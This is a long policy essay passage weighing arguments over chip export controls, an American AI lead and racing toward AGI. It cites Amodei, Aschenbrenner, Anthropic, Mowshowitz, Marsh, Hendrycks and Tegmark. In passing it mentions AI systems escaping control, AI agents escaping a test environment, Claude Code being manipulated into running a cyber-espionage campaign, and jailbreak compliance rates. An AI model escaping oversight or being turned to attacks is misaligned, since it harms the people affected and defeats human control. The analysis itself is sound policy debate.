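Leopold Aschenbrenner had already supplied such a reason in "Situational Awareness", published four months before Amodei's essay. He argued that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. Companies could then run millions of automated researchers and fit perhaps a decade of progress into a year, so superintelligence would soon follow. He thought a lead of a year or two could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991.

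Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of developing advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, because he did not think a start-up could be trusted with superintelligence. His model was the Manhattan Project. The companies might become partners or contractors, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. Amodei also wanted companies and governments to cooperate closely, but did not propose a single state project. A single project would end the race between American companies, but it would also put the most powerful technology in the country under one chain of command.

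They also disagreed about what would keep China behind. Amodei relied mainly on chip controls. Aschenbrenner thought China could make adequate chips of its own and build power stations faster than America could, so he worried more about theft. He believed security at American laboratories was so poor that China would steal their algorithms and finished models, and he wanted to secure the laboratories before anything else.

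He justified the lead partly on safety grounds. He argued that a leader two years ahead could use some of that time for alignment research when AI began to improve itself, while a leader two months ahead would have no time to spare. Once American victory was clear, Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise to leave its government alone, and China would give up the race. Under Amodei's offer to adversaries, too, China would negotiate only after it had in effect lost.

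### The argument step by step

The two versions combine into one argument with six premises. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) contains the fullest reasoning for most of them.

1. Powerful AI is near. Amodei means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own and runs in many copies at once. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer.
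2. It gives lasting power to whoever has it first. Each generation of AI can help to build the next, so a leader may pull further ahead.
3. Authoritarian use of it would be catastrophic. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that limit, and citizens might never be able to overthrow such a government.
4. Compute is the bottleneck. China has the talent and the energy, but it can't make enough advanced chips.
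5. Democracies can hold a lead, at least for a few years, if they keep chips and chipmaking tools from their rivals.
6. A secure leader can afford caution, for instance by delaying a model.

The obvious objection to the second premise is that China and America both have nuclear weapons, so neither could safely conquer the other. Amodei replied that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, attack the satellites that detect launches, or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. A government might also win through propaganda and surveillance, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He admitted that all of this might be infeasible but thought the stakes were too high to rely on deterrence.

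Hawks and safety advocates who favour a lead can agree on the four middle premises, although they need different versions of the third. A hawk needs to believe only that better AI would make China more dangerous to America. A safety advocate who thinks AI might kill everyone must also believe that the danger of a lasting AI-powered tyranny is great enough to justify building a technology that may escape control. Amodei addressed this when he argued that even a balance of power might leave the world divided into autocratic blocs, each impossible to overthrow.

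Hawks can argue for chip controls without assuming that powerful AI is near, because chips help a rival's military and economy either way. Amodei wrote that he would oppose selling them to China even if powerful AI were much further off. But safety advocates who favour a democratic lead do rely on that assumption, because if powerful AI were far off, there might be time to negotiate limits or solve alignment before anyone could build it.

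Only safety advocates need the sixth premise, because hawks value the lead for its own sake. If the leader uses none of its margin for safety, the lead only determines which country's AI gets out of control first. The safety argument for leading therefore depends on what the leader will do once it is ahead.

The list also leaves out both groups' assumption that China would keep building if democracies stopped. Without that assumption, the simplest way to be cautious would be to agree to stop.

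### The case in 2025

In January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, argued for stronger export controls in an op-ed, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. Later that month Amodei replied to critics of the controls in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". He argued that DeepSeek had only come close to American models that were several months old, and that the controls were slowing Chinese companies down.

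Most of the essay's strategic argument depends on how many chips China could get. Amodei thought truly powerful AI would need millions of them. If China could buy that many, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, a situation he called a bipolar world. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his warning that this balance might not last, because China could direct "more talent, capital, and focus to military applications". If the controls kept the chips out of China, the United States and its allies would have at least a temporary lead. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his argument that such a lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI could help build better AI.

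Under this argument parity is unacceptable, which rules out the most natural basis for an agreement between two rivals. Amodei proposed no talks with Beijing, but he did try to limit the hostility. NBC DFW reported that he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"* noted his clarification that the controls were not meant to deny China access to AI. He wanted to deny it military dominance. 404 Media's writer objected that an American and a Chinese "AI dystopia" were not the only choices.

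Anthropic's case came closest to the hawks' when it went to Congress. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether the Chinese Communist Party could close the gap. He made four requests:

- Congress and the administration should keep chip controls strict and refuse to sell China chips close to Nvidia's Blackwell in performance, including the H200.
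- The United States and its allies should restrict chipmaking equipment country by country and stop servicing Chinese factories.
- Officials should close the loopholes that let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, and should consider barring those companies from leading American models.
- Washington should develop voluntary standards for trusted AI with its allies.

Chhabra warned that selling chips to China could come to look as foolish as letting it into the World Trade Organization. He also criticised the Biden administration, where he had worked, for not acting decisively or quickly enough.

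He gave the senators reasons to doubt that America would stay ahead without such measures. China had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity generation in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and its manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice the size of America's. He said China trailed on only one major input, compute. The best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's and were produced in far greater numbers. He also described a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code tool into carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

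In his testimony, Chhabra did not raise talks with Beijing or argue that a lead gives its holder time for caution. He mentioned misaligned behaviour as one of the risks of Chinese models and complained that leading Chinese laboratories did not usually publish their tests for it. His trusted-AI standards would have encouraged, but not required, developers to test models before release. The senators could have accepted everything he asked for without worrying that an American company might lose control of its AI.

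### Spending the lead

Amodei restored the safety argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a 38-page sequel to his 2024 essay. Amodei acknowledged a "genuine tension" between taking time to build AI carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian states. If all the companies in democratic countries slowed down, he wrote, the authoritarian countries would simply carry on, and nobody had a way to enforce an agreement to stop. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". (In September 2026 he called for the industry to moderate its pace.)

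He did see a way to slow down slightly. Denying chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies would delay them for a few years, and democracies could "spend" that buffer on building powerful AI more carefully, as long as they still moved fast enough to win comfortably. Laws and industry standards would manage the race between companies inside the democracies. This is a much more specific version of Aschenbrenner's margin for safety. It also depends on domestic regulation, because an American company can't use a lead over China to slow down if an American competitor is a month behind it.

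The lead would leave only limited time for safety work. Amodei doubted that it could last more than a few years, since China would eventually make its own chips. The leader also can't use all of that time for safety without losing the lead. The plan works if the crucial safety work takes months, or perhaps a year. If alignment turns out to need decades of research, the lead would only postpone the problem.

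Besides chip controls, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for defence but not for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda, and he wanted close scrutiny of AI companies, including his own. He ranked democratic governments with advanced AI just below the Chinese Communist Party among the actors he feared might misuse it. He described himself as a sceptic of "most kinds of international cooperation on AI", but made an exception for biological weapons, because even dictators do not want terrorists to have them. He also hoped for an international taboo on AI-powered repression, which would mostly constrain governments like China's.

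### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, presented the argument as a choice between two futures. The company estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thought China had stayed this close through talent, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. Anthropic thought the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they closed those routes.

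In the first scenario, policymakers close the loopholes in the chip controls. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. Better AI helps democracies defend their computer networks and attracts more countries to their coalition, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second scenario, policymakers leave the loopholes open or relax the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its cheaper models and data centres spread through poorer countries, where Beijing gains influence.

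The scenarios are illustrations, and Anthropic did not attach probabilities to them. Neither scenario includes an American laboratory losing control of a system or a binding agreement between the two governments, though both possibilities matter to the argument. To support its belief that a lead was achievable, Anthropic cited an analysis that put Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

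On safety, Anthropic argued that close competition encourages recklessness. If Chinese laboratories are just behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A large lead would relieve some of that pressure. Anthropic also cited evidence that Chinese developers were less careful. As of the previous year, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests made with a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

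These findings support the view that a Chinese model would be easier to misuse than an American one of equal ability. They do not show that American companies would use a longer lead to be careful. Anthropic no longer described the lead as something to use up, and in its favourable scenario the lead keeps growing. Its three requests were to close the loopholes in the controls, to deter distillation and restrict access to American models, and to promote exports of American AI. None of these would make an American developer slow down. The last two would help Anthropic's business, although the company had given up some revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-owned firms.

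The paper was more open to diplomacy than Amodei's January essay. Anthropic supported safety discussions with Chinese experts "when possible" and thought they were most likely to succeed when America had a large advantage. These discussions could take place while the competition continued, whereas under the 2024 plan the coalition would offer its rivals terms once it had isolated them. But the company did not explain why Beijing would cooperate more readily from a weaker position. Chinese officials might well see an invitation to discuss safety as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

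### The coalition and the rules at home

In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* turned to domestic regulation, which had been missing from the case for a democratic lead. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had until then concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and export controls, which he called "not enough". He proposed a system like the one that regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the others. The government could block a model that failed or have it withdrawn. He thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material.

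This proposal makes the premise about caution somewhat more credible, because a company that has to pass a loss-of-control test before release would have to use part of the lead if its model failed. Many hawks would support Amodei's chip policy without it, though.

The geopolitical part of the essay is a more detailed version of the entente. Amodei wanted coalition members to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely while denying them to adversaries, and he endorsed the MATCH and Overwatch acts as a first step. Members would also coordinate safety rules, share economic benefits and defend one another with AI. He suggested that a country three years behind in powerful AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

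Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Democracies would join first, followed by less similar countries willing to meet the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually belong. China could join in principle, but the Communist Party would have to dismantle much of its surveillance system first, so the offer is closer to a demand for political change than to an arms-control proposal. If some regimes stayed out, Amodei proposed to "contain and outcompete" them.

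### Critics who support the controls

Some readers reject the whole strategy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs called Amodei's view of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and said he was arming an American government that was itself behaving aggressively. But some of the strongest criticism has come from people who share Amodei's fear of AI and agree with him about chips.

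In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz fully endorsed Amodei's case against selling chips to China, writing, "It really is this simple." But he objected to Amodei's commitment to racing and did not think an "aggressively adversarial framing" would lead to good outcomes. He pointed out that countries have always used new technology to gain power over one another, and that the United States was presumably the country most likely to use AI that way.

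Mowshowitz also doubted that "democratic" would remain a useful description of the winner. Democracies have flourished partly because governments need their citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Once AI can do that work, citizens of any country that has it lose much of their hold over the state. Amodei shared this worry and proposed legal limits on what democratic governments could do with AI. They disagree over whether such limits would hold once the state no longer depended on its citizens.

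Mowshowitz's objection about timing does the most damage to the safety argument. He thought Amodei had described a country of geniuses as if it would stay at roughly that level for years while governments competed over it. Mowshowitz expected it to start improving itself immediately, so that the world would have "passed the point of no return" before that contest could unfold. If he is right, a leader would have to use its lead to be careful before it built powerful AI, when the rivalry gives it the strongest reason to hurry. Amodei had argued that a lead would grow because AI would help build better AI, but the same process would also shorten the time available for caution.

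Mowshowitz also noted that Amodei did not discuss preparing the means to slow down in an emergency. He suspected that Amodei left this out for rhetorical reasons, because raising it might lose the audience he wanted to reach. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quoted, pointed to a change in Anthropic's standards. In 2023 the company had written that signs of serious danger "may be sudden and hard to spot", so it should assume the worst until it had good evidence otherwise. In January 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" before much more significant action. The mandatory tests he proposed five months later could provide some of that evidence. But if the warning signs are as hard to spot as Anthropic feared in 2023, a leader that waits for them may lose control with most of its lead still unused.

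## The case for chip controls without a race

Some safety advocates want to keep advanced chips from China without asking American developers to hurry. Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to this view. He endorsed Amodei's case for chip controls but objected to Amodei's commitment to racing. The appeal of this view is that chip controls could extend the United States' lead, and so give it more time, without requiring anyone to build more capable and dangerous systems.

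### Holding a rival back

Amodei explained this reasoning in February 2025, when Jordan Schneider of the publication ChinaTalk asked him how he had come to support export controls after the safety community had warned for years about racing. Amodei, who also wants some acceleration, said that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its adversary back. He argued that speeding up leaves less time to be careful, whereas holding the adversary back widens the gap without using up that time. Anthropic made a similar point in 2026, when it described America's task as largely "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up".

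Amodei was most worried about a race in which America and China were level. Each would have economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither could stop without falling behind. Opponents of American AI legislation had been warning that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and he thought they were right. He suggested that with a two-year lead, America might spend six months making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead. He admitted that the approach might be futile.

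Chip controls can create a lead, but someone still has to decide to use it for alignment work. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh describes several futures that differ mainly in who makes that decision. In one, which he calls "burn the lead", the US government builds a lead of at least a year, gets developers to build the most capable AI they can still control, and puts that AI to work on alignment until the lead runs out. In another, a company that is somewhat worried about alignment tries to do the same with its own lead over competitors. In the worst, the leading company is not worried about alignment at all, and only a handful of its employees work on it.

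Marsh, writing as a guest of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the two company-led futures were the most likely. A wider gap between America and China would not help much in either without a law that made American companies slow down together.

Spending the lead would also leave the rivalry in place. Marsh sees four ways for the United States to get out of a government-backed race:

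- It could build AI powerful enough to impose its will on China.
- It could hand control to a superhuman AI that might be misaligned.
- China could see one of these coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war.
- The two countries could make a deal after all.

Most people who want controls without a race hope for the deal. Marsh expects it to be harder to reach later, because by then both countries would have spent years making chips and hiding things from each other.

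### Fewer developers

The blog post *Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues more simply that humanity is in greater danger the more actors have powerful AI, and that controls reduce the number who can get it. It compares the controls to nuclear non-proliferation, arguing that keeping weapons from other countries while cooperating with them on reactor safety is better than non-proliferation alone, and that either is better than relying on diplomacy.

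A rough calculation shows how much removing one developer would by itself reduce the risk. Suppose that six developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a system. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. With five developers it is about 23 per cent. Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company at or near the frontier in early 2025, so keeping China out would have removed one developer from a mostly American list.

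For controlling the pace of AI development, the number of governments involved matters more than the number of companies. Amodei pointed out that one law can bind every American developer, whereas no authority governs both the United States and China. If all frontier developers were American, Congress could set the pace for all of them, though it would still have to choose to do so.

The post concedes that people who agree that few should hold powerful AI may not agree on who. Chip controls create winners and losers, and American researchers often assume that the winners should be the United States and its allies. A Chinese researcher who shares their fear of catastrophe has no obvious reason to accept that.

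It is doubtful that chip controls will slow AI down everywhere, which some supporters also hope for. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip the government keeps from a Chinese buyer goes to someone else, very likely an American developer. The world's total computing power stays the same, and the companies at the frontier have more of it.

Unlike controls on finished chips, controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips China can add to the world's supply. Someone who wants slower AI therefore has a better reason to support the MATCH Act than a ban on selling finished chips. Marsh also thought controls on the machines were somewhat more promising, but because they delay China's ability to make its own chips, while controls on finished chips give it a reason to develop that ability faster.

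### Counting chips

An agreement to limit AI would need some way to catch cheating, and large numbers of advanced chips are hard to hide because they need buildings, power and cooling. Marsh proposes that the US government start a registry now of the location and owner of each AI chip above some performance threshold. Intelligence agencies could find most of the large data centres abroad from the heat they give off, and the government could use its existing legal powers to demand the information at home. China might later compare the list with a registry of its own.

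Knowing where the chips are would not show what they are used for, so Marsh also wants a device or package that data-centre owners could install to block training of new models while still allowing approved models to run. He thinks this would meet less resistance than unplugging the chips, because AI companies earn revenue by running models. The government would need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. Marsh suggests trying the package in small American data centres first.

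Chip controls can help with some of this. The tracking mechanism in the Chip Security Act, for example, would tell officials where exported chips are, which is most of the information a registry requires. But controls also give Chinese companies a reason to smuggle chips and to buy Chinese ones, and both kinds are hard to track in an American registry. A treaty inspector would rather find a million American chips with trackers in China than half a million chips of unknown origin. Marsh therefore prefers to allow exports of chips with verification mechanisms, so that buyers get more computing power by accepting more inspection. He is unsure whether ordinary export controls are good or bad, and says opinions within the AI Futures Project vary.

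### Bargaining from strength

Supporters often add that China will agree to limits sooner if it is losing. A deal is possible only if each country prefers it to what it expects from continuing the race, which negotiators call its best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Chip controls make continuing the race more attractive to Washington and less attractive to Beijing.

The effect of chip controls depends on which country is holding out. Controls make Beijing more likely to sign a deal if Washington wants one and Beijing is reluctant, but they make Washington less likely to sign if Beijing is already willing. Marsh presents both cases and doesn't choose between them. When both countries are already fairly keen, he thinks, making the race safer for one of them may remove the overlap that would have let them agree.

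A large American lead also means America would have to give up more to reach a common limit. The nuclear record does not clearly support either side. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when America had far more warheads. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

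*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025), a much-discussed plan, combines strict control of chips with a rejection of the race for dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would succeed only if China and other rivals did nothing to stop it, which they do not expect.

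*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already in a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state knows this and so has a reason not to try. The paper still calls for America to compete by using AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, but not to bid for a monopoly.

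Hendrycks also argued to Lawfare, a law and national security publication, that a plan to race ahead assumes one country will have a large lead, and he did not think anybody could count on that.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat the most capable chips much like enriched uranium, knowing where they are and keeping them away from people who might misuse them, mainly terrorists and other rogue actors. They want China to guard its own chips, as the nuclear powers guard their own material, because Beijing has as much to fear from an AI-made virus as Washington does. They also criticise selling advanced chips to adversaries, but the main purpose of their non-proliferation policy is one that China could share, which sets it apart from the controls Washington has adopted.

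Oscar Delaney examines the deterrence argument step by step in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. For deterrence to work, rivals would have to fear for their survival if one state built superintelligence alone, and be willing to use force to prevent it. A state might miss the moment to act, distrust its intelligence reports, or decide that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country was riskier than doing nothing.

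If the argument does hold, it is awkward for anyone who wants to use a lead to slow down. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which restates the plan, argues that powerful states would refuse to accept a large disadvantage in AI. A two-year American lead would put China at such a disadvantage, whether America gained it by sprinting or by keeping chips from China. Someone who favours controls without a race could answer that China would feel less threatened by a leader that was visibly taking its time. But Beijing would have to be able to verify that for itself, so the answer depends on the same inspections that a treaty would need.

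### How far the controls have slowed China

China seems to have far less computing power than the United States. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many effective altruist readers, put the American advantage at ten to one in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten. He compared how many calculations each country's chips could perform in total, and judged that a tenfold advantage gave a lead of one to two years. Converting chips into years this way is a rule of thumb, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by less than it predicts.

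Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that China's best models trailed America's by "several months or more". He relied on industry benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long autonomous tasks. Chhabra's estimate in July was six to nine months. Both figures are imprecise because developers can train a model to do well on a known test, and American companies may have stronger unreleased models.

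If Anthropic is right that smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation keep the gap narrow, better enforcement would widen it. But following is also easier than leading because the follower already knows what works, and export rules can't change that. In either case, the gap is well short of the two years in Amodei's example.

Chan also told the committee that the controls may not explain the whole shortage of chips, because Chinese laboratories have less money than American ones. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, planned to spend just over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Liang had an interest in seeing the ban lifted, but his remark is still direct evidence that the controls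 hurt at least one capable laboratory. Alibaba might well have planned to spend more if it could have bought the best chips.

#### Huawei's output

The forecast that Anthropic cited for Huawei, which The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* also reported, matches figures that Chris McGuire published for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. He compared Huawei's announced product plans and estimated chip output with Nvidia's, and projected that Huawei would have 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

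The percentage compares Huawei's total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, with Nvidia's. It can therefore fall while Huawei's output grows, if Nvidia's grows faster. It leaves out China's other chip designers and includes chips that Nvidia sells worldwide, so it does not measure China against the United States. Both sets of numbers are forecasts, and Huawei's depends heavily on how many usable chips SMIC gets from each wafer.

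The US government's estimate for the previous year was also low. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The estimate came from his own bureau, which had a stake in showing that its controls worked. There is no estimate from an independent body with access to Huawei's factories.

#### Smuggling

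Amodei argued in early 2025 that the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of several types. That figure came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, and DeepSeek had not confirmed it. The estimate included about 10,000 H100s, which must have been smuggled or obtained through a shell company. Nvidia had lawfully sold some of the others before a 2023 rule closed a loophole. Amodei said a million chips would be much harder to get, because they would cost close to $100 billion and a purchase of that size is hard to hide.

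Smuggling has since turned out to go beyond supplying one laboratory. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median is of the same order of magnitude as Kessler's ceiling for Huawei's output in 2025. Smuggled Nvidia chips may therefore have mattered about as much to China as Huawei's own, which would fit Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips supply up to a third of China's computing power.

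Megaspeed, a Singapore company, spent $4.8 billion on Nvidia's chips. At Amodei's rough price, that would have bought about 50,000 chips, as many as he thought DeepSeek had in total. Investigators have not established how many reached China. If most did, one buyer could have supplied enough chips for another DeepSeek, though still far fewer than the millions that Amodei thinks the most powerful AI will need.

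#### Rented compute

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby went further and called the race a dead heat. After visiting four Chinese cities, he argued in the New York Times that Chinese firms had got round the controls by renting data centres abroad, according to the digest *Op-Ed* (2026). He thought Washington should give up trying to stop China and work with it on safety. His reporting is good evidence that Chinese firms rent data centres abroad, but Chan's benchmarks are better evidence about who is ahead.

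Renting also complicates Alexander's ten-to-one figure, because a data centre that an American company owns in Malaysia may count as American even if a Chinese company uses most of it. Schneider told Amodei that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was Oracle's largest customer. Amodei worried less about renting than about sales, because an owner can cut off a tenant at once, whereas a buyer can go on training new models. He still thought governments would have to stop large-scale renting. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to do this, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

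In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra asked where China would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and the energy. Schneider suggested that SMIC would have overtaken Intel. Comparing China's progress with what it would have been without the controls is the right way to judge them, but nobody can observe that alternative. Chinese developers describe shortages, and some spend effort and money getting around the rules, so the controls have likely slowed China, though by how many months is a guess.

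### The case for selling

Nvidia and David Sacks think the leading country will be the one whose technology everyone else uses, and that supporters of the controls are trying to win the wrong contest. They argue that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips write their software for those chips and then find it hard to switch. If Washington cuts them off, they have to write it for Huawei's chips instead. Huawei then gains customers, revenue and engineers, improves its products, and eventually sells them in other countries. America loses the income and any influence that came from China's dependence on American technology.

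Chinese firms would not need to match Nvidia quickly for this to happen. Amodei thought China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he dismissed the point because he expected the critical period to be between 2026 and 2030, which made 15 years "almost irrelevant". Someone who does not expect powerful AI by 2030 has no such reason to dismiss it. For that person, Sacks's policy accepts a small short-term risk in exchange for a long-term position in the market.

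Sacks found unexpected support in a New York Times article that Schmidt and Selina Xu published in May 2025, two months after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. They wrote that the countries that adopt and spread a technology fastest win. Sacks cited the article against the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which he described as almost 200 pages of regulation that hindered even close partners. Schmidt and Xu also thought that Chinese companies had learned to do more with less because of the controls.

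The strategy also has a safety argument, though Sacks does not make it. A China that runs on American chips would be easier to inspect than one that runs on Huawei's, especially if the chips had trackers. This is close to Marsh's idea of allowing exports in return for verification. The administration's conditions for selling the H200, such as testing in the United States, did not go nearly that far.

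Supporters of the controls reply that a country's AI capabilities depend on how much computing power it has, regardless of who sold it the chips. A chip in a Chinese data centre trains Chinese models and earns Nvidia a single payment. Selling chips also gives America little leverage, because it can't take them back. Nvidia's absence would make little difference to Huawei's sales while Chinese demand for AI chips far exceeds supply, because Huawei can sell all it makes.

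Amodei was blunter at Davos in January 2026, when he told Bloomberg that the H200 sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). The comparison is poor, since most buyers of AI chips want them for ordinary business, but it shows how much his position depends on what he expects AI to become.

Beijing's own conduct has weakened the case for selling chips to China more than anything else. It discouraged purchases of the H20, and none of the chips that Washington had approved for sale by May 2026 had shipped. Chinese leaders do not seem willing to depend on American chips. A defender of Sacks can answer that the controls made them unwilling, which may be partly true. But Washington can't reverse that by offering to sell again, because every shipment depends on a licence that the next administration could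 revoke.

Renting computing power to China would give America more leverage than selling it chips, for the reason Amodei gave. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes banning all chip sales to China while giving Chinese companies broad access to computing power in the cloud, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The writer admits that Beijing would find this condescending, and sees no clear safety reason to hold back Chinese models that are well below a dangerous level. That judgement was easier to make before July 2026, when AI agents escaped from their test environment. A US rule has since restricted renting as well.

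### Objections from people who fear AI

Chinese self-sufficiency in chips worries some safety advocates as much as it worries Nvidia. Chip controls, and the registries and trackers that might have supported a treaty, become ineffective once China can make its own chips. Controls on chipmaking machines delay that, but Marsh warns that they may also speed up the growth of China's own chipmaking-machine industry, which could outweigh the delay in the long run. The usual reply is that Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before October 2022. The controls probably did more to make Chinese companies pursue it urgently than to make the state pursue it.

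#### Taiwan

Some people fear that the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely. China has less to lose by attacking if it already can't buy advanced chips from the island's factories. Meanwhile, America's lead in AI comes to depend on those factories, which are within reach of Chinese missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this dependence as a serious weakness and want the United States to make more chips at home.

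Some critics also argue that governments have usually reserved restrictions this severe for countries that commit aggression, and that the threat of sanctions deters China less if it already faces them in peacetime. However, China still buys large numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips that the controls do not cover, and its leaders would decide whether to invade mainly on other grounds. The controls probably raise the risk of war only slightly, but a war over Taiwan would be so destructive that even a slight increase matters.

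#### Talks

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* was a reply to Zilan Qian, who had argued that people should stop calling export controls "AI safety". She described American researchers who told Chinese colleagues about their work on the controls and expected them to approve. She warned that using the phrase for a policy aimed at China makes it harder to discuss safety with Chinese people, even on matters where both countries want the same thing.

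The post agrees about the bad manners and concedes that controls hamper engagement somewhat. But the people who work on controls, at RAND or in government, are usually not the people who talk to Chinese laboratories, and some exchanges on safety practices have succeeded while the controls were in force. Chinese developers also have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe and do not need Americans to teach them. This defence works better for exchanges between researchers than for a treaty, because the same government negotiates the treaty and imposes the controls, and Chinese officials can't separate the two.

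The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* questions whether Washington can have controls without a race. It says American policy moved in 2021 and 2022 from preventing anyone from misusing AI to preventing China from using it. The policy then became to help American companies pursue AGI while slowing China down. If those two goals have been linked from the start, safety advocates who support slowing China also strengthen a coalition that wants to help American companies pursue AGI. Supporters of controls without a race can point to the domestic AI safety rules that Amodei and others now want, but those rules have much less backing in Congress than the chip bills do.

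#### If any superintelligence is fatal

Some safety advocates believe that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that the first one will probably kill everyone, whichever country builds it. For them, a lead is worth having only if it helps prevent that first system. Chip controls delay China, which is behind, but not the United States, and they may bring the first superintelligence sooner if they send more chips to American companies.

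People with this view can still find uses for the controls. Washington could offer to lift them in exchange for a joint ban, and a ban would be easier to enforce with fewer chipmaking machines in the world and a good count of its chips. But both uses depend on a government that wants a ban. If it wants to win the race instead, the controls give American companies more chips and a longer head start towards the system these advocates most want to prevent.

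## The case against racing

Some AI safety advocates think the United States would lose a race to AGI even if it finished first. MIT professor Max Tegmark made this argument in October 2024 in an essay attacking Amodei's entente strategy, *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* ("hopium" is slang for false hope).

### An arms race or a suicide race

The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark thinks a race to AGI would be a "suicide race", in which both countries lose massively if either one finishes. His reasoning runs as follows:

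1. If the West scales AI quickly in order to win, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety.
2. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it.
3. The winner will therefore build something that nobody controls, and both countries will lose to it.

Tegmark's argument assumed that AGI would arrive before a way to control it, but did not depend on when. He pointed out that AI had advanced much faster than most researchers expected, while alignment had proved harder. The leading companies spent far less on alignment than on making their systems more capable, and members of their safety teams kept resigning. He thought most of what companies called alignment only trained models not to say bad things, which he compared to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views.

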